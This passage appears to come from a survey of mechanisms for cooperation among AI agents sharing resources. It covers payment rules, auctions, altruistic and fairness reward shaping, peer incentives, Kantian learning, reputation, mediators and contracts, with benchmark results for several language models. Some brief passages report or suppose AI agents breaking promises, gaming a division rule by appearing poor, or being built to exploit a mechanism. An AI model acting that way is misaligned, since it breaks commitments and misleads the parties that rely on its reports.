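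Further gaps in what agents see don't always make this worse. As long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other, paying agents their marginal contribution still guarantees half the optimal value, however large the group is. The guarantee weakens when agents are blind to each other. If *b* agents can see nobody but the others can see them, the price of anarchy is 1 + *b*, capped at the number of agents. With three blind agents in a group of ten, it is 4. The three may all pick the same attractive location, and none of them would learn that it has added nothing.

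Marginal contribution is the best available rule in this case, so the designer can't make up for the missing information by changing the payoffs. Adding one communication link may help more.

Singh and Brown reach a very different result for tasks where each extra agent at a resource adds more than the one before. The best rule for these tasks is to reward each agent with what the resource would be worth if that agent were there alone. Even this rule has a weak guarantee. If a resource is worth the square of the number of agents at it, ten agents may spread out and produce 10 when they could have produced 100 at a single resource, and no other rule guarantees more. Since the rule uses no information about the other agents, a communication failure can't hurt it.

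### Paying contributors from a fixed budget

A subsidy of 1 − *k*/*n* per unit works only if the operator can afford to pay it to everyone. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform with a fixed budget *B* that wants outsiders to contribute something, such as datasets or computing power. Each agent decides whether to take part. It knows its own cost, but the platform doesn't. The paper measures an outcome by its value to the platform, not by the sum of the agents' payoffs, and compares that value with the value of the best group of agents whose total cost fits the budget.

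One rule pays each contributor the budget times its marginal contribution, divided by the total value. Suppose the budget is 100 and two datasets are worth 10 each alone but only 15 together, because they overlap. Each adds 5 to the other, so each contributor receives 100 × 5/15, or about 33. With diminishing returns, the payments never exceed the budget.

The guarantee follows from what agents outside the group have turned down. Let *V* be the platform's value at an equilibrium, and suppose an outsider with cost *c* would add *D*. It would be paid *BD*/(*V* + *D*), and it stays out only if this is no more than *c*. Its contribution *D* is therefore at most

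*V* × (*c*/*B*)/(1 − *c*/*B*)

The agents in the best group have a total cost of at most *B*. If no single cost is more than a fraction *λ* of the budget, adding them all would raise the value by at most *V*/(1 − *λ*). The price of anarchy is then at most

(2 − *λ*)/(1 − *λ*)

The best possible value is at most 2.01 times what the platform gets if no cost exceeds 1 per cent of the budget, and at most 2.11 times if none exceeds 10 per cent. The platform is therefore guaranteed about half of the best possible value without asking anyone about costs, and no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

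The payment rule also affects stability. The Shapley value divides a joint gain by giving each agent its marginal contribution, averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined. Anagnostides and colleagues found cases where payments based on it leave no stable set of participants, even though each cost is small. Agents that use no-regret learning still achieve about half of the optimum on average under either rule.

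The guarantee of one half depends on both small costs and diminishing returns. If one agent's cost can equal the whole budget, no deterministic rule has any guarantee. A rule that chooses at random between paying agents for their marginal contributions and paying a single agent limits the loss to a factor of 3. The guarantee of one half also doesn't apply if contributions are valuable only in combination, as when two halves of a dataset are useless apart.

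### Auctions between AI agents

An auction can set the price when the operator doesn't know what the agents would pay. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders therefore bid less than the item is worth to them, and the item can go to an agent that values it less. If an item is worth 10 to one agent and 6 to another, the first might bid 5 and lose to a bid of 5.50. Welfare, which includes the seller's revenue, is then 6 instead of 10.

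At any equilibrium of a first-price auction for a single item, expected welfare is at least 63 per cent of the optimum, which means a price of anarchy of at most 1.58. If the bidders' values are independent, this minimum rises to 86.5 per cent. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this loss is likely in a market where AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. They show that close rivals raise the minimum, for example from 63 to 82 per cent if at least two bidders always value a prompt at half the expected highest value or more.

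The researchers then simulated a market of 110 language models, using data on how well each had answered about 30,000 test prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of a correct answer minus a cost based on its size. The auction reached 99.2 per cent of the best possible welfare at a typical equilibrium, and 98.8 per cent at one the researchers had steered towards low welfare. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average performance on that type reached 89.4 per cent.

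Competition explains much of this efficiency. In a market with one strong general model and three weak or specialized ones, the loss at the unfavourable equilibrium was 5.1 per cent. When a second general model replaced one of the weaker ones, the loss fell to 0.8 per cent. A platform can create some of this competition by entering a model of its own that bids its true value.

The simulation calculated bids from equilibrium strategies instead of letting language models choose them, so it doesn't show that deployed agents would bid this way. The Q-learning sellers kept prices high without any agreement, and bidders might similarly learn to keep their bids low. That would reduce the seller's revenue and might also let the wrong bidder win more often.

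### A planner that learns how to divide the pool

People designed the rules above by working out in advance how agents would respond. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, instead trained a planner to find a rule by trial and error. Fifty simulated agents form a network, and each has a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperating agents contribute to these pools, the contents grow by up to half, and the planner decides how to divide each pool among its members. Agents tend to copy neighbours that earn more. An agent whose own stock falls too low can't contribute.

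Two simple rules for dividing a shared pool failed in opposite ways. When every member received the same share, free riders did better than contributors, and cooperation fell to almost zero. When shares were proportional to contributions, about half the agents cooperated, but those that had stopped contributing received nothing, ran out of resources and could never start again. Inequality also grew, to a Gini coefficient of about 0.65.

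The planner's reward was the average stock of all agents after each step. On networks with a few highly connected agents, the planner brought cooperation to nearly 100 per cent within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Well-connected agents belong to more pools, so roughly this much inequality would remain even if everyone cooperated and every pool were split equally.

The planner was difficult to train because early mistakes could end cooperation before it had learned anything. It succeeded in seven of eight runs when it first imitated three hand-written rules, one of which shifted between equal and proportional shares as the pool changed. It failed in all eight runs without this guidance, and in all eight when the researchers left out the shifting rule. Its success therefore depended heavily on starting from a good human design.

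The trained planner was less reliable on new networks and in runs of 20,000 steps. On two of the four types of network, cooperation rose and then declined. Oin and colleagues therefore approximated the planner with a simpler rule. For each pool, the rule combines equal shares, proportional shares and a share reserved for the pool's owner, with weights that depend on the owner's number of neighbours and the group's average stock. Owners with few neighbours keep more for themselves in some conditions, while those with many neighbours share more equally when their group is rich.

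The simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four types of network, including new ones, and an operator can read it before using it. But it still requires a record of every agent's stock and contributions, and the power to divide every pool. The agents in the simulation only copied their neighbours and did not look for ways to exploit the rule. An agent that could plan ahead might try to appear poor or change its connections to receive a larger share.

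## Changing what each agent learns to maximise

Charges and subsidies do not change an agent's goal. A developer can instead change the goal itself, so that the agent learns from something other than its own payoff. The simplest change adds the other agents' payoffs, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the agent's own. A selfish agent has a weight of 0, and an agent with a weight of 1 maximises welfare.

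### How much weight is enough

In the contribution game with a constant return, an agent that pays in one unit loses 1 − *k*/*n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 agents gains *k*/*n*. The agent is willing to contribute if the weighted gain to the others covers its own loss:

*w*(*n* − 1)*k*/*n* ≥ 1 − *k*/*n*

Solving for *w* gives

*w* ≥ (*n* − *k*)/(*k*(*n* − 1))

With a multiplier of 2, the weight has to be at least 1/3 for four agents, 0.4 for six and 0.495 for 100, but it never has to exceed 1/*k*. As the group grows, a contributor gets back less of its unit, but more agents share in the benefit. With a multiplier of 2, an agent that values others' payoffs at half its own will therefore contribute in a group of any size.

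The appropriation game has no such threshold. If all *n* agents have the same weight, their total use is

*n*/(*n* + 1 + *w*(*n* − 1))

Ten selfish agents use 0.91 of the pool and reach 33 per cent of the best welfare. If each agent gives the others' payoffs a weight of 1/3 relative to its own, use falls to 0.71 and welfare rises to 82 per cent of the best. Only a weight of 1 lowers use to 0.5, the level at which welfare is highest.

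### Why altruism can make a bad outcome stable

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, applied this weighting to agents that choose among several resources. With linear delays, the highest possible price of anarchy is

(5 + 4*w*)/(2 + *w*)

This worst-case figure gets worse as the agents care more about one another, rising from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

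Their example is the three-agent game that produced a bad equilibrium under the corrective toll. An agent that leaves the longer option while the others stay on it cuts its own delay from 9 to 8, but raises the combined delay of the other two from 18 to 19. A selfish agent switches, but an agent with a weight of 1 has no reason to, because the harm to the others equals its own gain. The group can stay at three times the optimal delay because the first agent to leave increases the others' delay until they move too.

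The effect is larger when agents split a fixed cost. Suppose ten agents share a service that costs 20, when an equally good one costs 1. Each pays 2. An agent that switches to the cheap service saves 1, but the other nine then pay 2 more between them. An agent that gives the others' costs a weight of 1/2 counts that 2 as 1, which cancels out its saving. All ten may therefore stay and pay 20 times what they need to, whereas selfish agents would leave. In games of this kind the price of anarchy can reach *n*/(1 − *w*), which is 10 for ten selfish agents and 20 for ten with a weight of 1/2.

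Altruism does improve the best equilibrium. For linear delays, Chen and colleagues show that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + *w*), so when agents are fully altruistic, at least one equilibrium is always optimal. In simple load balancing, where each agent picks one resource from the same list, altruism also lowers the upper bound on the price of anarchy, from 4/3 at *w* = 0 to 1 at *w* = 1, provided that agents don't randomise. If half the agents are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the bound is 1.2.

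Mixed populations are riskier in complicated networks. For linear delays and a mix of fully altruistic and fully selfish agents, Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit of 7, though the actual worst case may be lower. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) considers very many small agents and finds that the worst case can be worse for a mixed population than for a selfish one. When delays rise very steeply, a tiny share of selfish traffic is enough to cause this, even on a network with three links. However, *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) cites an earlier proof that altruists can't increase total delay on one family of simple networks with linear delays. A developer who plans to introduce altruistic agents gradually should therefore test the mixed stages as well as the final one.

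### Agents that adjust their own weights

A fixed weight has to suit the game, which the developer may not know. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets agents adjust their weights as they learn, to lower the price of anarchy. Calculating the price of anarchy exactly would require knowing the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, so each agent estimates it locally, using only the short path from the group's current behaviour to its behaviour after the next learning step. If an agent's loss would rise from 10 to 10.2 along that path, its estimate is about 1.02. If its loss would fall, the estimate is 1. The highest estimate in the group is an approximate upper bound on the local price of anarchy, as long as the steps are small and losses change smoothly.

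A rising loss is informative because every agent is trying to reduce its own. If an agent's loss rises anyway, the other agents' changes must be harming it. The agent then responds in four steps:

1. It divides its loss among all the agents, itself included, in shares that add up to 1. At the start it keeps 99 per cent.
2. Each agent learns to reduce the sum of the shares assigned to it, so an agent that receives part of another's loss has a reason to stop causing it.
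3. While its own assigned loss is falling, an agent keeps its shares as they are.
4. If that loss rises, the agent changes its shares in the direction that should stop the rise.

The shares only move losses between agents, so the total stays the same. If two agents each keep a share *a* of their own loss, they behave as if *w* were (1 − *a*)/*a*. With two agents and a multiplier of 1.5, contributing requires *w* to be at least 1/3, so each agent would have to pass on at least a quarter of its result.

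Reinforcement learners usually can't calculate how a change in shares would affect everyone's learning, so they try a small random change for a few training steps and move the other way if their results get worse. Each agent has to broadcast its rewards, but the agents don't need a central coordinator.

Gemp and colleagues first tested the method on four drivers in a network with Braess's paradox. Ordinary learners all took the shortcut and needed 80 minutes, although 65 was possible. D3C drivers averaged close to 65 minutes, and they also had shorter trips than ordinary learners on 1,000 random networks with the same paradox. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, where each player decides separately how to treat each of the others, the method reduced the price of anarchy to 1.

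They also tested five agents in Cleanup, a contribution game in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned without reward, whereas D3C agents took turns eating and cleaning. Rewards improved slowly in HarvestPatch, the test closest to an appropriation game, in which agents must avoid stripping patches of apples.

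The method can also get stuck, because a local estimate can't reveal a better outcome further away. Gemp and colleagues describe a small game in which even fully cooperative agents settle on a poor outcome from some starting points.

It is less clear whether an agent should want to join. The researchers prove that learning leads to a Nash equilibrium under two conditions: there are no limits on what agents can choose, and the effect of each choice on the slope of every agent's loss outweighs its interactions with all other choices. A common pool doesn't meet the first condition, since no agent can take a negative amount. The equilibrium is also for the game in which losses are already mixed, so the proof doesn't show that an agent gains by agreeing to mix them.

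### Altruism and fairness together

Maximising the total can leave some agents with nothing, as it did with the two cleaners. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore gave agents a preference for equal results too. For two agents with long-run rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first learns to maximise

(*αR*₁^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*R*₂^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

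where *α* is the weight on its own reward. If *ρ* is 1, this is a plain weighted average. The lower *ρ* is, the more one low reward pulls down the result.

In Cleanup the researchers set *α* to 0.3, so each agent gave more weight to the other's reward than to its own. Under a plain weighted average, such an agent would value an outcome of 0 for itself and 10 for the other at 7, and an equal split at 5. With *ρ* at 0.2, the values are 1.7 and 5, so it prefers the equal split.

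The main test used two agents and a cleaning tool that failed half the time. The table shows the reward the pair earned per step and the number of runs, out of ten, in which both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning.

| Agents in Cleanup | Reward per step | Both clean |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and fair | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Rewarded for the group's average | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Averse to unequal rewards only | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
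| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

More altruism led agents to clean more, and more concern for fairness spread the work more evenly without increasing the total. In Harvest, a version of the orchard game, altruism mattered more. Two agents with both preferences earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents, and kept harvesting steadily while the selfish agents used up most of the apples.

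The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, and in both games Wei and colleagues first searched for suitable values of *α* and *ρ*. A pair of agents is also an easy case, because each can learn fairly quickly how it affects the other. Wei and colleagues warn that rewards an agent did not help produce add noise to its learning, and a larger group would generate more of these rewards.

### Peer incentives when rewards change

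Agents can also reward or penalise one another directly. Many such methods use an incentive of fixed size, which stops working if the environment's rewards grow. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens of fixed value. In the first section's table with two assistants, a token must be worth at least 1 to make restraint worthwhile, or at least 3 if all payoffs triple.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the incentive on the difference between the agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest reply it has sent.

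Suppose A is aggressive and B is restrained, so A gets 4 and B gets 1, and B's recent average is also 1. A reports 4, and B replies with 1 − 4 = −3. A then learns from a reward of 1 and B from a reward of 4, which swaps their payoffs. When both behave alike, their rewards don't change in the long run. Restraint is now always the better choice, because it earns 3 against a restrained partner, where aggression would earn 1, and 4 against an aggressive partner, where aggression would earn 2. Tripling all payoffs also triples the incentive for restraint.

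The researchers ran this method, called DRIVE, 20 times in each of four games, including Harvest with twelve agents. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. The researchers then made rewards grow steadily, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. DRIVE largely kept its level of cooperation, apart from brief dips when oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE got worse in every case but one. The proof that DRIVE adapts assumes that all agents' rewards change in the same way at the same time, so it doesn't cover a fault in one agent's sensor.

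### Learning only from matching actions

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) keeps the rewards the same and changes which experiences an agent learns from. It aims for a Kantian equilibrium, the economist John Roemer's term for the choice that each agent would want everyone to make. This equilibrium applies to symmetric games, in which all agents have the same options and the same payoffs for equivalent choices.

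A Kant-Q agent estimates, for each action in each state, what it would get if everyone took that action. In a fishery, for example, it keeps one estimate for each catch size at each level of the fish stock. After each step, the agent receives its own reward and one extra bit indicating whether all agents took the same action. It makes the usual Q-learning update if they did and otherwise leaves its estimates unchanged.

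In the contribution game with four agents and a multiplier of 2, an agent that keeps its unit while the other three contribute gets 2.5. An ordinary learner records this and comes to prefer keeping. A Kant-Q agent ignores the round because the actions didn't match. It learns only that contributing earns 2 if everyone contributes and keeping earns 1 if everyone keeps, so it contributes.

This rule also removes the non-stationarity that undermines ordinary independent learners. When all agents take the same action, the reward and next state depend only on that action and the current state, so every update could have come from a single agent choosing for everyone in a fixed environment. The other agents' learning affects how often all agents' actions match, but not the reward and next state to expect when they do. The standard proof for single-agent Q-learning then applies, and all agents' estimates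 converge to the same values as long as they keep matching on every action in every state. If each state has a single best action, the agents eventually agree on it.

However, matches are rare in large groups. In the fishery experiment, agents choose among eight catch sizes and explore half the time. The chance that five agents all try a particular size that none of them currently prefers is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million, and training lasted only a million steps.

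Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this with a shared random seed. Before training, all agents set their random number generators to the same value. During training they choose every action at random, so they all draw the same action at each step without exchanging messages. After a fixed number of steps, they stop exploring and use the action with the highest estimate. The number of steps they need barely grows with group size.

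### The fishery with 5 and 200 agents

The fishery follows GovSim's rules. The lake is scaled to hold 20 tons per agent, so the sustainable catch is still 10 tons per agent each month. The researchers trained each kind of learner five times and then let it fish for up to 12 months.

| Learner | 5 agents: months | 5 agents: tons each | 200 agents: months | 200 agents: tons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
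| Kant-Q, shared seed | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, 10% exploration | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, 50% exploration | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |
| Friend-Q | 1 | 20 | – | – |

A Friend-Q agent stores a value for every combination of the agents' actions and assumes that the others will choose the actions that give it the highest value. In the fishery, it assumes that the others will catch less so that it can catch more, and because every agent does this, they all ask for too much. Each agent's table has 8⁵ entries per state with five agents, and with 200 agents it would be too large to store.

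Agents whose team reward was the group's average catch did well when there were five of them and they explored little, but they shared the fish unequally. After training with 50 per cent exploration, they took almost nothing. Random catches average about 21 tons, so when agents explored half the time, their random catches alone exceeded what the lake could replace. The agents probably learned to hold back to compensate, and kept doing so once exploration stopped.

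The shared seed explains more of Kant-Q's success here than the matching rule does. With the seed, every step is a match, so the rule never excludes anything. Ordinary independent Q-learners with the same seed would make the same updates as Kant-Q, but the researchers gave the seed only to Kant-Q. Their prisoner's dilemma test is better evidence for the rule because the two agents explored separately. In that test, Kant-Q learned to cooperate, while independent learners and Friend-Q learned to defect.

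Some pools also need agents to behave differently from one another. When 100 assistants choose between two identical servers, the best outcome is an even split, but a rule that considers only identical choices sends them all to the same server. Bharadwaj and colleagues guarantee an efficient result only for games in which each agent always does better when another shows more restraint. Their guarantee also compares the result only with outcomes where nobody randomises.

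### Agents that do not adopt the rule

With all of these methods, an agent that ignores the rule can exploit those that follow it. Suppose three of four agents in the contribution game have a weight of 1/3 or more, and the fourth is selfish. The three contribute and get 1.5 each, while the fourth gets 2.5. The three still do better than if nobody contributed, when they would get 1 each. If only two agents contribute, they do no better than that, and a lone contributor gets 0.5.

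In the appropriation game, adopters can end up with nothing. If nine agents have a weight of 1 and the tenth is selfish, the tenth expands until it uses half the pool. That is the best total use for the group, so any use by the other nine would lower welfare, and they use nothing. Welfare reaches its maximum of 0.25, but all of it goes to the selfish agent, and an operator who tracked only welfare would miss this inequality.

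Gemp and colleagues prove that D3C agents do better than selfish ones in their version of the prisoner's dilemma. With six D3C agents and four selfish ones, each D3C agent has a loss of about 8.2, compared with at least 9 for each selfish agent. But the players in that game treat each opponent separately, so the D3C agents can cooperate with one another and not with the selfish ones. Agents that share a common pool can't do this, because any agent can catch the fish that another leaves in the lake.

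DRIVE penalises an aggressive agent only if that agent reports its reward and learns from the adjusted one. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by withholding reports, since it also gives up the benefits of the exchange. But in the table with two assistants, an aggressive agent that withholds its report keeps a reward of 4, whereas an honest report would leave it with 1. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies are also a weakness. Because an agent adds the lowest reply it receives, a single dishonest neighbour can penalise it unfairly.

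Kant-Q has no defence against defectors either. During training, an agent that always defects prevents all the agents from cooperating at once, so the others never update their estimate of the value of cooperating, and their behaviour depends on arbitrary starting values. After training, the fishers would keep acting as if everyone followed their policy. If one of five took 50 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each, only 10 tons would remain, and the lake would refill to 20. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents follow the same rule and switching to self-interested play if they don't.

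### When one operator runs every agent

The objection does not apply if one operator runs all the agents that use the pool and cares only about their combined result. An agent that took more than its share would take it from the operator's other agents, so the operator has no reason to build one. This could be true of a fleet of agents on a company's own servers. The operator can also choose the shared seed, collect every agent's rewards and update all the agents at once, which avoids the risky period of partial adoption.

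Running most of the agents may not be enough. In the appropriation game with ten selfish agents, each gets a payoff of about 0.0083. If one operator makes its agents maximise their combined payoff while the others stay selfish, its agents act like one large user.

| Agents the operator runs | Their total if each is selfish | Their total if they act together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
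| 9 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

An operator that runs five of the ten agents loses half its payoff if it restrains them, because the other five take much of what the restrained agents leave. Restraint increases the operator's payoff only if it runs at least nine of the ten.

Copies of one model don't necessarily share an operator either, because each may act for a different user. One developer could supply all the assistants on the rate-limited service and train every copy to hold back. But each user would still want their own job finished first, and could switch to a competitor whose assistants hold back less.

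## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A user who can switch to a less restrained assistant will accept restraint only if they benefit from it. Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can make restraint beneficial even if the agents remain selfish. They change what an agent can respond to or commit to, whereas a tax or subsidy needs an operator to set the price.

### The threat to stop contributing

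Suppose the same *n* agents repeatedly play the contribution game with a constant return. Each agent contributes until any agent fails to, then keeps its unit in every later round. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

While everyone contributes, each agent gets *k* a round. An agent that keeps its unit gains 1 − *k*/*n* once, but then gets only 1 a round, because nobody contributes any more. With a discount factor of *d*, the later losses are worth (*k* − 1)*d*/(1 − *d*) now. The breach doesn't pay if this is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

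*d* ≥ (*n* − *k*)/(*k*(*n* − 1))

With *k* = 2 and *n* = 4, an agent that stops contributing gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later round, so a discount factor of at least 1/3 is enough to keep it contributing. The others' threat to stop contributing in response is credible, because an agent whose partners have stopped does best to stop too.

The same expression gave the weight *w* at which an altruistic agent contributes. An altruist counts what its unit brings the others now, while a selfish agent facing the threat counts the equal amount that the others' units will bring it in the next round. In this game, the threat can therefore get a selfish agent to contribute if it gives the next round as much weight as an altruist would need to give the others' payoffs.

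The discount factor can also stand for the chance that another round follows. If the agents know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to contribute in it. The threat then gives them no reason to contribute in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When the threat weakens

The threat of punishment is weaker when agents change partners, because new partners haven't seen the breach. Suppose a group stays together after each round with probability *p*, and otherwise its members join new groups where nobody knows their past behaviour. An agent can then be punished for a breach only while the group lasts, so *dp* replaces *d*. With *d* = 0.95, four agents need at least a 35 per cent chance of staying together for the threat to work. Anonymous assistants on a rate-limited service may have almost no chance of staying together.

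Hidden actions have a similar effect. If the other agents notice a kept unit only with probability *q*, four agents with a multiplier of 2 need a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + 2*q*), which is 0.83 when *q* is 0.1.

Group size matters less to the formula, which never requires more than 1/*k*, than to how easily agents can notice a kept unit and how often accidents set off the trigger. In a group of 100 with a multiplier of 2, one kept unit lowers everyone else's payoff by only 0.02. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance of setting off the trigger in any round is 4 per cent with four agents and 63 per cent with 100. A more forgiving rule would tolerate accidents, but it would also let agents keep a unit now and then without consequence. Agents that stop contributing as punishment hurt the whole group, including those that did nothing wrong.

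### Reputation, mediation and contracts with three agents

Tewolde and colleagues, whose benchmark produced the earlier results on one-round dilemmas, use a contribution game with three agents and a multiplier of 1.5. Each agent's payoff depends on how many of the other two contribute.

| Others that contribute | Agent contributes | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

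With reputation, agents meet new partners each round and see their records. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it by keeping its unit when both partners are in good standing. Agents contribute only if both partners are in good standing. Suppose C keeps its unit against A and B and gets 2 instead of 1.5. When C next meets D and E, all three keep their units and get 1 each. C gains 0.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later round, so it has no incentive to keep its unit if its discount factor is at least 1/2, the same threshold as under repetition.

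D and E should not lose their standing for this. But an agent that later meets D can only tell that D was responding to an offender if it also sees C's record. Offenders also harm everyone else. If one agent in ten is in bad standing, an agent in good standing in a group of three has two partners in good standing 81 per cent of the time. In a group of 64, all 63 of its partners would be in good standing about once in 760 rounds.

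A mediator is a third party to which agents can delegate their move. It announces in advance what it will do for each number of delegating agents. In this game, it should contribute all three units if all three agents delegate, and otherwise let each delegating agent keep its unit. If A and B delegate, C gets 1.5 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If A or B stays out, C loses nothing by delegating, because it keeps its unit. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, even if the agents never meet again.

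If the mediator contributed for anyone who delegated, C could stay out, keep its unit and get 2. Requiring every agent to delegate prevents this but lets a single agent block cooperation. With 64 agents and a multiplier of 2, a mediator could instead contribute only once 40 have delegated. Each of the 40 would get 1.25 and have reason to stay, because the mediator would not contribute if one of them left. But the 24 that didn't delegate would each get 2.25.

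A contract requires agents to pay one another depending on their actions, and takes effect only if all of them accept it. Suppose any agent that keeps its unit must pay 1, split between the other two. Without this payment, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its unit instead of contributing it, whatever the others do. The payment turns that gain into a loss of 0.5, so all three contribute and get 1.5 each, and nobody has to pay. An agent that refuses to sign can expect only 1. The contract works like a charge on keeping, but the agents impose it on themselves and the money stays among them.

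### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of these results. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, a mediator or a contract makes the payoffs of the better outcome possible in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation do the same if another round is likely enough. For reputation, the full result requires unlimited records that include partners' earlier partners. With shorter or simpler records, they prove a weaker version, in which the agents' threats need not be credible.

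The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If all the other agents always keep their units and reject every contract, an agent can do no better than to keep its own. In the three-agent game, all four mechanisms can lower the price of stability from 1.5 to 1, but the price of anarchy remains 1.5. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents reach the better equilibrium.

### Six models under each mechanism

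The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Besides the contribution game, the models played three games for two players:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.
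- In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named it takes 2 points from the other.

Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. Under repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design took effect. The table shows the share of the gain from full cooperation that the models achieved, where 0 per cent means that everyone defects.

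| Mechanism | Four games | Contribution game only | Four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | 10% | – |
| Reputation, partners only | 32% | 17% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

The contribution game was harder than average under every mechanism except contracts. In this game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing the best choice whatever the others did, and the group often needed only one good proposal. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when the winning plan was sound.

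Reputation did worst, although agents should have lost more than they gained by not cooperating. In the contribution game, an agent that kept its unit would gain 0.5 but could expect to lose about 0.98 over the next three rounds. Yet all the models except the two Gemini versions kept their unit in at least half of first rounds. Across the games, they also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record.

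The models cooperated less when they also saw the records of their partners' partners, even though in theory players need those records to tell a punisher from an offender. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, the models tended to cooperate more with shorter records and with a lower chance of another round, but a lower chance should weaken the threat of punishment. The models were evidently not following the rule in the proof. The average also combines very different results from different games. With the simpler records, the models achieved 67 per cent of the gain in the trust game but only 4 per cent in the traveller's dilemma.

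### Why selection can work in either direction

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to models with higher payoffs. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and each share grew or shrank over 1,000 steps according to the model's payoff.

Without a mechanism, models that don't cooperate benefit from one that does and earn more than it. In the contribution game, GPT-4o contributed most often and had an average payoff of 0.93, while the other models averaged 1.03 to 1.04. As users abandoned such a model, the others lost the contributions they had been exploiting, so average cooperation and payoffs fell.

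With a mediator, a model that delegates less reliably earns less. GPT-4o averaged 1.06, compared with 1.33 for Claude, which delegated more reliably. As GPT-4o's share shrank, the remaining models found willing partners more often and earned more. Repetition and contracts also reduce a defector's earnings, because under repetition its partners stop cooperating with it, and under a contract it has to pay. The researchers didn't run this test for reputation, because payoffs there depend on the whole changing set of partners and can't be assigned to fixed match-ups.

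The rise to 99 per cent under repetition was measured in groups of two or three. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, imitation nearly eliminated contributions even though each game lasted 20 rounds. Selection in the benchmark was also limited to six existing models. A developer could build an agent to exploit a particular mechanism, a possibility the researchers leave to future work.

### Promises, code and plain language

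Software automatically carried out every contract in the benchmark. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares such contracts with looser commitments. In its game, two agents bargain with each other instead of sharing a common pool, but they face the same problem of trust. The agents are copies of the same model. Each crosses a board of coloured tiles and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. Each starts with mostly one colour of chip, so it may need the other's help. The agents can promise to supply chips for some of each other's steps, but can later break the promise.

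On average, agents failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. When the agents could first negotiate a contract that software enforced, their combined reward rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

A contract in plain language did less well than one in code. At each step, a separate judge model read the negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished 79 per cent of the time with a contract in code, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with one in plain language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of tiles, and the judge was highly accurate. But agents with a plain-language contract more often assumed that it already gave them what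 they needed, and turned down other trades they still had to make. A vague agreement can therefore be worse than none, even if a third party interprets it correctly.

### Punishment and shared norms

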